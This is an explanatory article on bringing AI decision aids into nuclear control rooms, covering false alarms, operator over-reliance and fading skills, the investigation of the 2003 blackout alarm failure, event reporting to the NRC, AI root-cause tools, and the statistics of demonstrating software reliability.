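A crew told that a detector is "99 per cent accurate" may treat each alarm as near-certain, and a crew that has answered ten false alarms may start to ignore them. Both are mistakes. The alarm has raised the chance of a fault from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent, which justifies a prompt check but usually not an expensive repair. A crew that ignored every alarm would be correct for about 91 per cent of them, but would miss every fault the detector caught, which is 99 of every 100 faults.

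The best response is to look for a second piece of evidence. If another detector with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance of a real fault rises from 9 to about 91 per cent. If both detectors use the same drifting sensor, the second alarm adds little evidence. Independence matters in defence in depth for the same reason.

Engineers can also reduce the false alarm rate. If it were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, half of the alarms in this example would be real. This usually requires a higher threshold, which misses more small faults, as in the NRC's pump study. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. At a 1 per cent rate, a tool that checks a pump hourly gives a false alarm about every four days, and one that checks every second gives 36 an hour.

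### Plant, sensor or software?

After noticing an alarm, the operator has to find out what is wrong, usually by comparing instruments. If one of four pressure channels disagrees with the others, its sensor is probably faulty. If pressure, temperature and flow have all changed as they would in a leak, the plant probably has a leak. A machine-learning monitor adds a third possible cause, its own software, which may be wrong if the monitor raises an alarm while every underlying reading looks normal.

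An AI tool may be right even when operators can't confirm its output from their gauges, because plants buy such tools to find patterns across many sensors that no person would see on a gauge. Bainbridge described this difficulty long before modern machine learning. She asked how a human can judge whether a computer's decisions are acceptable if the computer makes them because human judgement isn't good enough, and she called this "an impossible task". Her partial answer was that the computer should work by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees can't trace the steps to find where the disagreement begins. Operators often can't trace the steps of learned systems, since explanation methods may not reflect what the model computed.

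Independent evidence is more useful to an operator than a fuller explanation from the same model. According to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project suggested that, for high-stakes decisions, AI output be checked against fixed rules or physics models, or that AI be used only as a secondary analysis alongside conventional methods.

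Language models may help with the comparison. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a model connected to a simulator of a laboratory test rig. The model's instructions included the rig's operating limits, such as 80 °C for the coolant loops. As the rig went from idle to generating power, the model compared 31 simultaneous measurements. It attributed a power output of zero to fully inserted control rods rather than broken equipment, although there were readings for voltage and current. It also flagged readings that made no physical sense, such as negative flow rates. This kind of reasoning suits the task, but the scenario was a routine start-up, and an operator would already suspect a negative flow rate.

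The Argonne sodium loop test of a physics-based tool is stronger evidence because it used real equipment. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that the engineers believe the test showed the tool can be trusted in complex systems. The test involved only one false reading on one sensor, which is too little to support that claim.

Screens can mislead a crew even when the sensors and software behind them work correctly. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines 59 official event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. About four in ten events involved a poor interface, such as a confusing label, a misleading layout or a display whose wording did not match the procedure. The odds that staff had departed from the procedure were 2.35 times as high in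 those events as in the rest.

That ratio is very uncertain. With about 25 events in one group and 34 in the other, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run at least from 0.8 to 6.6, so the data are compatible with no link. The reports also leave out near misses that operators corrected in time, so Xiao and colleagues treat their frequencies as lower bounds. The count of interface problems is still a useful warning for anyone adding an AI panel to a control room, because the panel adds labels and wording that the crew must match against its procedures.

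### Trusting advice too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when other evidence should have raised doubts, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is correct. Both can develop from ordinary experience. Someone who has checked a reliable tool a hundred times and found nothing wrong learns that checking is a waste of effort, and so accepts the tool's next error. Someone who has chased a string of false alarms learns to distrust the alarms, even when one is real. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators made every decision themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

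The best measurements of what happens when AI advice is wrong come from medicine. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw the output of an ordinary AI model for some cases, and for others the output of a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw highlighted areas on the chest X-ray, meant to explain the model's output. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent.

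| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations should have exposed the bias, since they highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the lungs' condition. They recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on these figures, the harm without explanations would outweigh the benefit if the biased model were used in more than about one case in five.

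Members of a reactor crew check one another, follow written procedures and train together on simulators, which should make it easier for them to catch bad advice than for a clinician reading cases alone. But a crew may have less time, and it sees real emergencies far less often than a hospital doctor sees pneumonia. The medical result shows that professional expertise does not always prevent over-reliance, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a control room.

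A plant can measure whether operators over-rely on an AI tool only if its tests include cases where the tool gives bad advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports on a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers recommend testing people and the algorithm together, under good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

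*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study in emergency medicine, uses a design that nuclear researchers could copy. Thirty-five physicians and advanced practice providers worked through 12 short cases: three without AI, three with information that AI had assembled, and six with that kind of information and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could set its accuracy at 75 per cent. They told participants that it could make mistakes but not how often, which is roughly what an operator knows about a new tool.

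### Predicting what follows and taking over

An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of what has changed, what is about to change and what to do next. Bainbridge notes that this picture takes time to build, and that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When automation fails suddenly, the person who takes over doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

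Operators' skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few actions and little overshoot, but one who is out of practice makes it swing back and forth around the target, as an inexperienced operator does. This operator also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

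How much operators' loss of skill matters depends on how quickly a fault develops. Bainbridge thought that people had no hope of taking over when a failure unfolds within seconds, and that the response must be automatic. Her example was the pressurized water reactor. Protection systems already work this way. The loss of skill matters more in the slower hours afterwards. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down correctly, and the crew's decisions about cooling then determined the outcome.

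AI tools could help operators predict what an action should do. *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (2026) describes a language model that proposes a command together with a physical explanation. For a reactor, the explanation gives the expected final fuel temperature and the lowest coolant temperature expected during the change. Across 4,500 requests, the predicted fuel temperatures differed from those in a reactor simulation by 0.39 °C on average and by 1.76 °C at most. An operator could compare these predictions with an independent calculation before approving the command, and with instrument readings afterwards.

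A prediction is more useful than a general justification because a wrong prediction shows up as a mismatch. It won't reveal every bad command, since an agent can accurately predict what an unwise action will do, and the simulation may share the agent's blind spots about the real plant.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers disagree about how far the loss of awareness carries over to real control rooms. Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. After the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide, and how much control people had kept strongly affected their awareness. A later meta-analysis found a wider pattern, called the lumberjack effect after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation improves performance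 and reduces workload while it works, but worsens performance when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argued that the evidence for a degree-of-automation trade-off in complex work was weak. They tested for the trade-off by having expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room, and did not find it.

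Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what anyone could conclude. A null result is informative only if the experiment would have detected an effect, and expert crews are too scarce for large samples. Still, Jamieson and Skraaning used the right people in the right setting, which most earlier experiments did not. Their result is a good reason not to assume that laboratory effects apply at full strength to licensed crews. It doesn't settle what happens when a learned system gives a plausible wrong answer, because that is harder to notice than automation that visibly stops working.

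Practice is the main remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as specific responses. She thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. The most reliable automation may need the most investment in training, because it gives operators the least experience of dealing with problems.

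### Where decision aids help

There is also some evidence that computer support reduces errors and effort. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, cite studies in which the share of incidents due to human error fell from 49 to 41 per cent as control rooms went digital. They add that digital controls brought new errors, such as getting lost among screens or mistaking which mode a system is in. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of incident became more common, so the comparison is weak evidence at most.

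The benefit is easiest to see in tasks with a known sequence of steps. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) mapped the buttons and menus of a simulated Chinese gas-cooled reactor so that software could turn a written instruction into the right series of clicks. One line in a procedure can require several actions on different screens, and each is a chance to click on the wrong thing. Six graduate students worked through five tasks totalling 29 steps, under time pressure because the fastest earned a reward. Automated execution took significantly less time. But the sample was small, none of the students was a licensed operator, and saving time on a correct sequence doesn't show that anyone would notice a mistake in the sequence.

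*NuHF-Claw* describes an adviser that also monitors the operator, using a computer model of human thinking to estimate workload and chance of error. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, the software may not act without a person's approval. A learned classifier identifies the initial fault from 33 plant measurements. Xiao and colleagues say this eliminates the errors people make in manual diagnosis, but it replaces them with the classifier's own errors and takes away some of the practice that the approving operator would need to spot them.

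Much of the evidence on crews and automation is indirect. The NRC (2022) acknowledges that much of its human factors guidance rests on research from fields such as aviation and defence, on qualitative operating experience and on only a limited number of nuclear experiments. Its own simulator programme tested novices first and formerly licensed operators later. Newer work on AI support is also indirect. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four levels of support, one of them with AI, in a simulated chemical control room, but its 92 volunteers were mostly master's students, with a mean age of 25.

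Experiments with students can test whether a display is confusing, but not whether 20 years in a control room makes an operator quicker to doubt a bad recommendation, or whether years of good recommendations make the same operator slower to doubt one. The case for decision aids is strongest where the task is well defined, the advice is usually right and the operator can check it against an instrument that the software doesn't use. The crew at Three Mile Island had such an instrument, the temperature reading on the pipe below the valve, but had learned during months of routine operation to disregard it.

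## Tracing an error after an event

The crew at Three Mile Island had to interpret their instruments while the core was overheating. Investigators can later spend months comparing records and taking equipment apart, but their findings help only if they reach the next crew in time. The presidential commission found that a relief valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, as one later did at Three Mile Island. Operators at both plants cut the emergency cooling because the pressurizer looked full. At Davis-Besse, they spotted the open valve after about 20 minutes, the reactor was at low power, and the fuel survived. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions when the Three Mile Island accident happened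 eighteen months after the one at Davis-Besse.

### How a plant reports a failure and finds its cause

Most learning starts in a plant's corrective action programme, which receives the problem reports that staff file. Inside Government Contracts' *NRC Draft Cybersecurity Breach Rules* (2014) lists the steps of such a programme for security failures: documenting the failure, tracking it, looking for trends, correcting it and preventing a recurrence. NRC quality rules require the owner to find the cause of significant problems. An AI tool that ranks these reports therefore influences which failures get investigated.

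Root cause analysis works backwards from a failure to a cause the plant can change. Suppose a pump stops because a bearing seized for lack of oil, and the bearing lacked oil because a technician followed a procedure that listed the wrong quantity. Correcting the procedure protects every pump it covers, which replacing the one bearing would not do.

Plants must also telephone the NRC about serious events, within deadlines set by eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). The triggers that matter most here are:

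| Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or the crew departs from the licence's operating limits under the rule that allows this in an emergency |
| 4 hours | The protection system trips a running reactor, emergency cooling water enters the reactor in response to a valid signal, or the operating limits force a shutdown |
| 8 hours | A safety barrier is seriously degraded, a fault could have stopped a safety function from working, or the plant loses a significant portion of its control room indication |

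While the event continues, the plant must also immediately report any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood".

For most of these events, the plant must submit a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovery, under eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system*. The report must describe what happened, the cause and mechanism of each failure if known, how staff discovered it, what the plant will do to prevent a repeat, and any similar earlier events there. A report is required when a single cause disables two independent channels of a safety system, which can happen if both channels run identical programs. Loss of control room indication does not itself require a written report, but one is due if the loss significantly hampered staff in operating the plant safely.

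According to NRC training material, the reports are meant to help with emergency response and to feed experience back to plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry created in 1979 after Three Mile Island, also circulates lessons among its members.

### The alarm failure behind the 2003 blackout

One of the best-documented software failures in a control room was part of the blackout of 14 August 2003, which began in Ohio and cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight states and Canada. The local utility, FirstEnergy, monitored its lines with XA/21, a General Electric (GE) product that collected readings and raised an alarm when a line disconnected or a voltage passed its limit.

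*August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes the sequence. At about 2.14 p.m. the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The server running it failed at 2.41. XA/21 then moved the program to a backup server, as designed, but the program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server by 3.08. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen.

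The operators did not realize that the alarms had stopped, because a stalled alarm system looks the same as one with nothing to report. They also missed several clues. At 2.19 and 2.25, operators discussed with callers the failure of three remote terminals, and at 2.32 scheduling staff mentioned that totals in the system were not updating. Each server paged the computer staff when it failed, but the staff did not tell the control room, and after the restart they did not ask whether the alarms were working. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid value, and apparently nobody noticed. Between 3.05 and 3.42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. A neighbouring utility telephoned about a problem on a shared line, but the operator dismissed the call because it didn't match his own screens. An operator first told the computer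 staff about the missing alarms at 3.42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped.

Finding the fault took about eight weeks. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how about half a dozen GE employees, working with the utility and outside consultants, searched the alarm program's roughly one million lines of code. They reproduced the crash in GE's laboratory by feeding in alarms while deliberately slowing parts of the program. The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. Two processes had gained write access to the same data at the same moment, and their conflicting changes corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of a few milliseconds, and GE said the fault had never appeared in more than three million hours of operation.

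Investigators reconstructed the afternoon from recordings of telephone calls, operators' logs, timestamped computer records, and interviews. The engineers also had the source code and a working copy of the program, so they could test a suspected cause by reproducing the failure, then identify the faulty code and fix it. GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities.

The coding error explained the missing alarms but not the whole blackout. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council checked that each cause had existed before the blackout and was a necessary condition for it. The council held organizations and people responsible, such as those who should have managed the trees. The same reasoning applies to the software. A patch removes one bug, but the next silent failure will again go unnoticed unless computer staff tell the operators or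 an independent monitor checks that the alarms still work.

### What an inquiry into a learned system needs

GE's engineers searched code that people had written. To investigate a learned system, engineers need its human-written code as well as records of how developers trained the model and what inputs it received at the time of the event.

| Record | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs, with times | Whether a false or late reading led to the error |
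| Model version, thresholds and other settings | Whether the model under test is the one that ran |
| Training data, labels and choice of inputs | Whether the developers left out or mislabelled similar cases |
| For an assistant, the full prompt and the retrieved documents | Whether it had the right passage and misused it, or never received it |
| What the screen showed and what the operator did | Whether the output affected the outcome |

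A model's exact inputs are easy to lose. To save space, many plant databases store a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount, and they fill the gaps by interpolation. A model may therefore give a different answer on the stored data than it gave on the live signal. For a small model, storing every input takes little space. The NRC's experimental pump monitor took seven inputs once a second, or 604,800 values a day, which at eight bytes each comes to about 1.8 gigabytes a year.

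The settings in use during the event matter just as much. The NRC researchers doubled that monitor's alarm threshold during testing. An investigator who replayed a fault with the original threshold might see an alarm the crew never received and wrongly blame them for ignoring it.

Language models add a further difficulty, because they usually choose each piece of text partly at random. An investigator who can't restore the random numbers has to repeat the question many times. If a model gives the harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

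1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an AI assistant gives a particular answer 5 per cent of the time, 20 replays have only a 64 per cent chance of producing it at least once, and a 95 per cent chance requires 59 replays. Twenty replays without a bad answer are therefore weak evidence that the assistant gave good advice during the event. Turning off random word selection doesn't guarantee identical answers, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change which word ranks highest.

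### Why a successful replay may not give the cause

Once GE had reproduced the crash, its search was nearly over, because an engineer could then read what the program did at each step. Reproducing an error in a learned system leaves much of the search still to do, because running the same model on the same inputs only repeats the same arithmetic, which doesn't include a stated reason for the output.

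An investigator can experiment with a replay by correcting one sensor reading, removing one retrieved document or loading the previous model version, then checking whether the error disappears. This is like testing whether a cause was necessary for the blackout. If the assistant answers correctly once an outdated procedure is removed from its search results, the plant has found something it can fix, even though nobody can explain why the model used that procedure instead of the current one.

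A replay cannot vary some causes of an error. The pump monitor missed a heat exchanger leak because of the measurements its developers chose, so every replay would give "no alarm". If the developers had kept development notes, an investigator would find the cause there. Testing whether particular training examples caused an error requires retraining the model without them. Because two training runs can differ even on identical data, a convincing test needs several runs with the suspect examples and several without.

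Investigators may be unable even to run the replay when a plant uses a model on a cloud company's servers, because the plant usually doesn't hold a copy. The supplier may withdraw the model, replace it under the same name, or change the hidden instructions and filters around it without telling customers. After eight weeks, the time GE's engineers needed, an investigator who asks the same question may be testing a different system, and a correct answer would then prove nothing about the old one.

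A plant can avoid much of the problem by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, or by buying a contract that freezes the version, gives notice of changes and keeps old versions available. Local models may be weaker, and a frozen model keeps its known faults until the plant approves an update. These drawbacks may outweigh the benefit for a tool that helps people search records, but being able to repeat a decision is worth some loss of performance when the tool's advice can lead staff to disconnect sensors or delay repairs. The logs required by some AI laws, such as the European Union's for high-risk systems, help in part, but investigators can't use a log of outputs to rerun a model that is no longer available.

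### Would an event report reveal that AI was involved?

Plants file the written report on NRC Form 366. The required contents listed in the eCFR do not include whether AI was in use, which software version was running or what it recommended. The closest item is the manufacturer and model number of each component that failed. A machine-learning system that gives a wrong answer while working as designed may not count as a failed component, and a document assistant may not count as a plant component.

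Suppose an assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, an engineer follows it, and both trains of a cooling system become unable to start. The plant would have to report the event and discuss the human error behind it. A thorough author would mention the assistant in the narrative, since the rule requires causes and circumstances, but an author could satisfy much of the form by writing only "engineer used superseded procedure". Missed warnings would be even harder to find. If a monitor fails to flag a pump that is wearing out, the report will name the pump and describe how staff discovered the failure, but nothing requires it to mention the monitor.

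The NRC can demand more information about a complex or significant event, but its staff would have to suspect that AI played a part to ask about it. Many AI errors also won't trigger a report. If an engineer catches the outdated procedure in time, the only record may be in the plant's own corrective action programme. Some people who work with AI tools are also unsure how much authority the NRC has over them. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 meeting where participants discussed how far the agency's oversight extends to monitoring of equipment that is not safety-related.

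Nobody appears to have published a count of nuclear events in which AI played a part, but that isn't evidence that there have been none. The report form has no box to tick for AI, so an analyst would have to read the narratives and hope that the writers mentioned the software. Language software could speed up the search, but it can't recover a fact that the writer left out. The NRC is working with French and German organizations on ways to classify and analyse such narratives by machine, with experts still making the judgements.

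Other changes may make discovery harder. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a cut of about 38 per cent in resources for NRC safety inspections, which leaves inspectors less time to look through problem reports that are never sent to the NRC. Part 53, the alternative rules for new reactors that became final in March 2026, requires nearly the same details as the old event report, according to the eCFR.

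In September 2026, the NRC also proposed revising its requirements for reporting non-emergency events and defects (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). None of the main changes Hale lists concerns AI. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the date for what seems to be the final version. NRC staff concluded in 2022 that the agency could drop six of its non-emergency notifications.

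### Using AI to find root causes

Root cause analysis involves a lot of reading, and several groups want AI to do some of it. At the May 2026 meeting, Jacob Farber of Idaho National Laboratory presented an AI "co-pilot" for the task (slides in Iyengar, *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, 2026). The software gathers alarm logs, work orders, procedures and past analyses, and links them in a map of which components depend on which. It then proposes causes, weighs the evidence for and against each, and gives the engineer a ranked list.

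Farber's slides give no figure for how often the top-ranked cause is correct. Utilities have supplied real data for testing the laboratory's algorithms, including more than 1,000 sensor hours, which is equivalent to about one day of readings from 42 sensors. That may be enough to test fault detection, but it is very little for judging explanations of rare failures.

Metroscope, which sells diagnostic software, reported at the meeting that its software is 90 per cent reliable for faults in steam cycles, the part of a plant that turns steam into electricity. Its slides do not explain how the company measured this. Metroscope also estimates that plants have an average of five performance faults a month. If 90 per cent means that nine diagnoses in ten are right, a plant would get a wrong one about every two months. That error rate could be acceptable for finding lost output, but the 90 per cent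 figure does not cover safety systems or the human and organizational causes that a root cause analysis has to find.

One of the company's examples shows how to check such a diagnosis. After a plant start-up, its software attributed a loss of 6 megawatts to a leaking drain but couldn't identify the valve responsible. A second model, which tracked valve positions during the start-up, identified three that had stayed open. Operators closed them and regained the 6 megawatts, which confirmed the diagnosis without anyone having to understand the model.

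False records can mislead an investigation, as a case from another supplier, Curtiss-Wright, shows. Its software detected that the oil for a bearing was running about 20 °F too hot. The control system showed the oil pump running, but someone who checked the machine found it stopped. The pump had tripped shortly after starting, without an alarm. An AI investigator with access only to the digital records would have assumed the pump was working, and might have built a careful but wrong case that a blocked cooler was the cause.

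If the system under investigation also uses machine learning, nobody can fully trace either its output or the co-pilot's. The co-pilot may repeat the system's mistake if both use the same sensor data or the same underlying language model. It can also narrow the inquiry, because engineers who receive a list of plausible causes may stop looking for others. Investigators should therefore write down their own hypotheses before they see the co-pilot's list, check the original record behind each piece of evidence, and confirm the cause on the equipment where they can. They should also keep a record of the co-pilot's inputs and version, because its advice is now part of the evidence.

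A laboratory could measure the software's accuracy by giving it the records of past events whose causes engineers have confirmed, then counting how often it lists the true cause first and how often it omits it. The testers would have to remove the original conclusions, and any later documents that mention them, from the files the software can search. Otherwise, it might score well just by looking up the answers, since past root cause analyses are among its normal inputs.

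## Proving reliability before use

Regulators need evidence that a protection system will work before an accident puts it to the test. For equipment that stands idle until needed, engineers express reliability as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when it should. A value of 0.0001, or 10⁻⁴, means an average of one failure in 10,000 demands. For equipment that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, they use a failure rate per hour.

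### How many tests to run

Suppose a system fails each demand with probability *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a system this bad to have little chance of passing them all. For a confidence level *C*, that chance must be no more than 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of tests:

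*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.0001 and *C* = 99 per cent, this is −4.605 divided by −0.000100005, or about 46,000 tests without a single failure. When *p* is small, the number of tests is about 4.6/*p*, so a *p* ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests. At 95 per cent confidence, the number is about 3/*p*, or 30,000 tests for the same *p* of 0.0001.

The last column of the table assumes one test rig and one minute per test.

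| Failure probability to demonstrate | Tests at 99 per cent confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 32 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 88 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

The 99 per cent figure means that a system with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 demands would pass all 46,050 tests only 1 time in 100. It does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that the tested system is good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before testing.

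### Conditions behind the calculation

EDF Energy (2024), part of the group that runs Britain's nuclear plants, sets out the conditions for statistical testing of this kind. Testers must draw the demands at random from the operational profile, a model of how the plant will use the device. The result of one test must not influence another, and a correctness checker, or "oracle", must catch every failure. The software must also stay the same, because passes by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with learned systems.

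Realistic demands are hard to produce even for a simple pressure trip, because testers have to simulate the accidents that raise pressure in roughly the right proportions. A learned system may also react to combinations of readings that nobody thought relevant, such as a hot summer together with a drifting sensor, so the test profile has to include those. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Distribution shift is a more severe form of this problem. If developers also trained the system on the simulator that supplies the tests, it can pass because it has learned the simulator's mistakes.

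Tests are not independent when testers count each reading, rather than each event, as a test. Ten thousand consecutive one-second readings from an afternoon of steady operation are closer to one test than to 10,000.

Software must stay unchanged during a reliability test, but a failure normally obliges the developer to find the fault and remove it, as Littlewood and Wright note in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. An engineer who corrects one trip limit can argue that the rest of the program is unchanged. Retraining gives no such assurance, because a network can lose what it learned before, as the boiler monitor did. The cautious course is to restart the count at zero, so a plant that retrained its model every month would never finish the 32-day test in the table.

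Checking whether a test succeeded is simple for a trip, since it only requires comparing a pressure with a limit and seeing whether the rods received a signal. For a diagnosis, the right answer may be uncertain, as it was for the maintenance records at Salem. If the check misses half the failures, the lowest failure probability that a test with no detected failures can rule out doubles. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the check now matter more than the number of tests.

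### Where testing runs out

Some industries require much greater reliability than one failure in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated that a tester with one copy of the system would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

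They also examined the shortcut of removing bugs one by one and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's testing time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 16 days for one with a single input a month. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. A reactor's shutdown system comes close, because real demands on it are rare even though its computers read the sensors many times a second. A test rig can therefore support a claim of one in 10,000 for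 a shutdown system, but not a claim of one in a billion for flight control.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began with no opinion of it. On their analysis, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running 1,000 more without failure, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running a million more. The development team's good record adds only limited confidence. If a method has produced an adequate system *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92 per cent after ten successes.

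Littlewood and Strigini advised designing plants that don't depend on such extreme reliability from software. They cited British nuclear guidance of the time, under which nobody could assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate equipment. In 2011 they objected to readers who had treated their argument as a universal numerical limit, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence. They also noted that requirements had become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British plant designed in the 1980s, had to achieve 10⁻⁷ overall, and the proposed UK EPR, the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C, had to achieve 10⁻⁹.

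### When two channels fail together

Nobody can test a whole protection system to a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, so designers multiply the failure probabilities of separate channels. If either of two channels can shut the reactor down and each fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million demands, provided their failures are independent.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as the same mistake in both programs. These common-cause failures alone have a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000 demands. The pair is therefore about 50 times more likely to fail than in the first calculation. Halving the unshared faults in each channel would make almost no difference.

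Worn parts rarely fail at the same moment. But when identical software runs in every channel, a fault that stops one stops them all, as researchers explained in a case study for REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research. FirstEnergy's backup alarm server failed this way in 2003.

Versions of a program written by different teams to improve reliability can still fail on the same inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

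Littlewood and Strigini point out that software versions written by separate teams can fail together even if the teams don't copy one another, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each of two versions fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one demand in a million. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

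Two neural networks trained on the same simulator would be especially likely to fail together, since an accident missing from the data is hard for both. Testing can't easily rule this out. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions seem to fail together once in 10 billion hours but actually do so once in 10 million, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

### Prior belief, proof and experience

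These arguments concern what an assessor can learn from testing alone, and researchers have tried several ways to add other evidence. In the Bayesian approach, the assessor starts with a stated belief about the system and updates it as test results arrive. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that good design and checking are best treated as evidence that a program has no faults at all. They call the probability that it has none its "probability of perfection".

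A belief of this kind can greatly strengthen a test. Suppose an assessor puts a 90 per cent chance on perfection, and supposes that a faulty program would fail each demand with probability *q*. After *n* passes, the chance of failure on the next demand is

0.1*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)ⁿ)

The worst value of *q* is close to 1/*n*, because a much worse program would have failed a test and a much better one poses little danger. After 46,000 passed tests, the result is below one in a million even at that value. An assessor who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would get 1/(*n* + 2), about one in 46,000.

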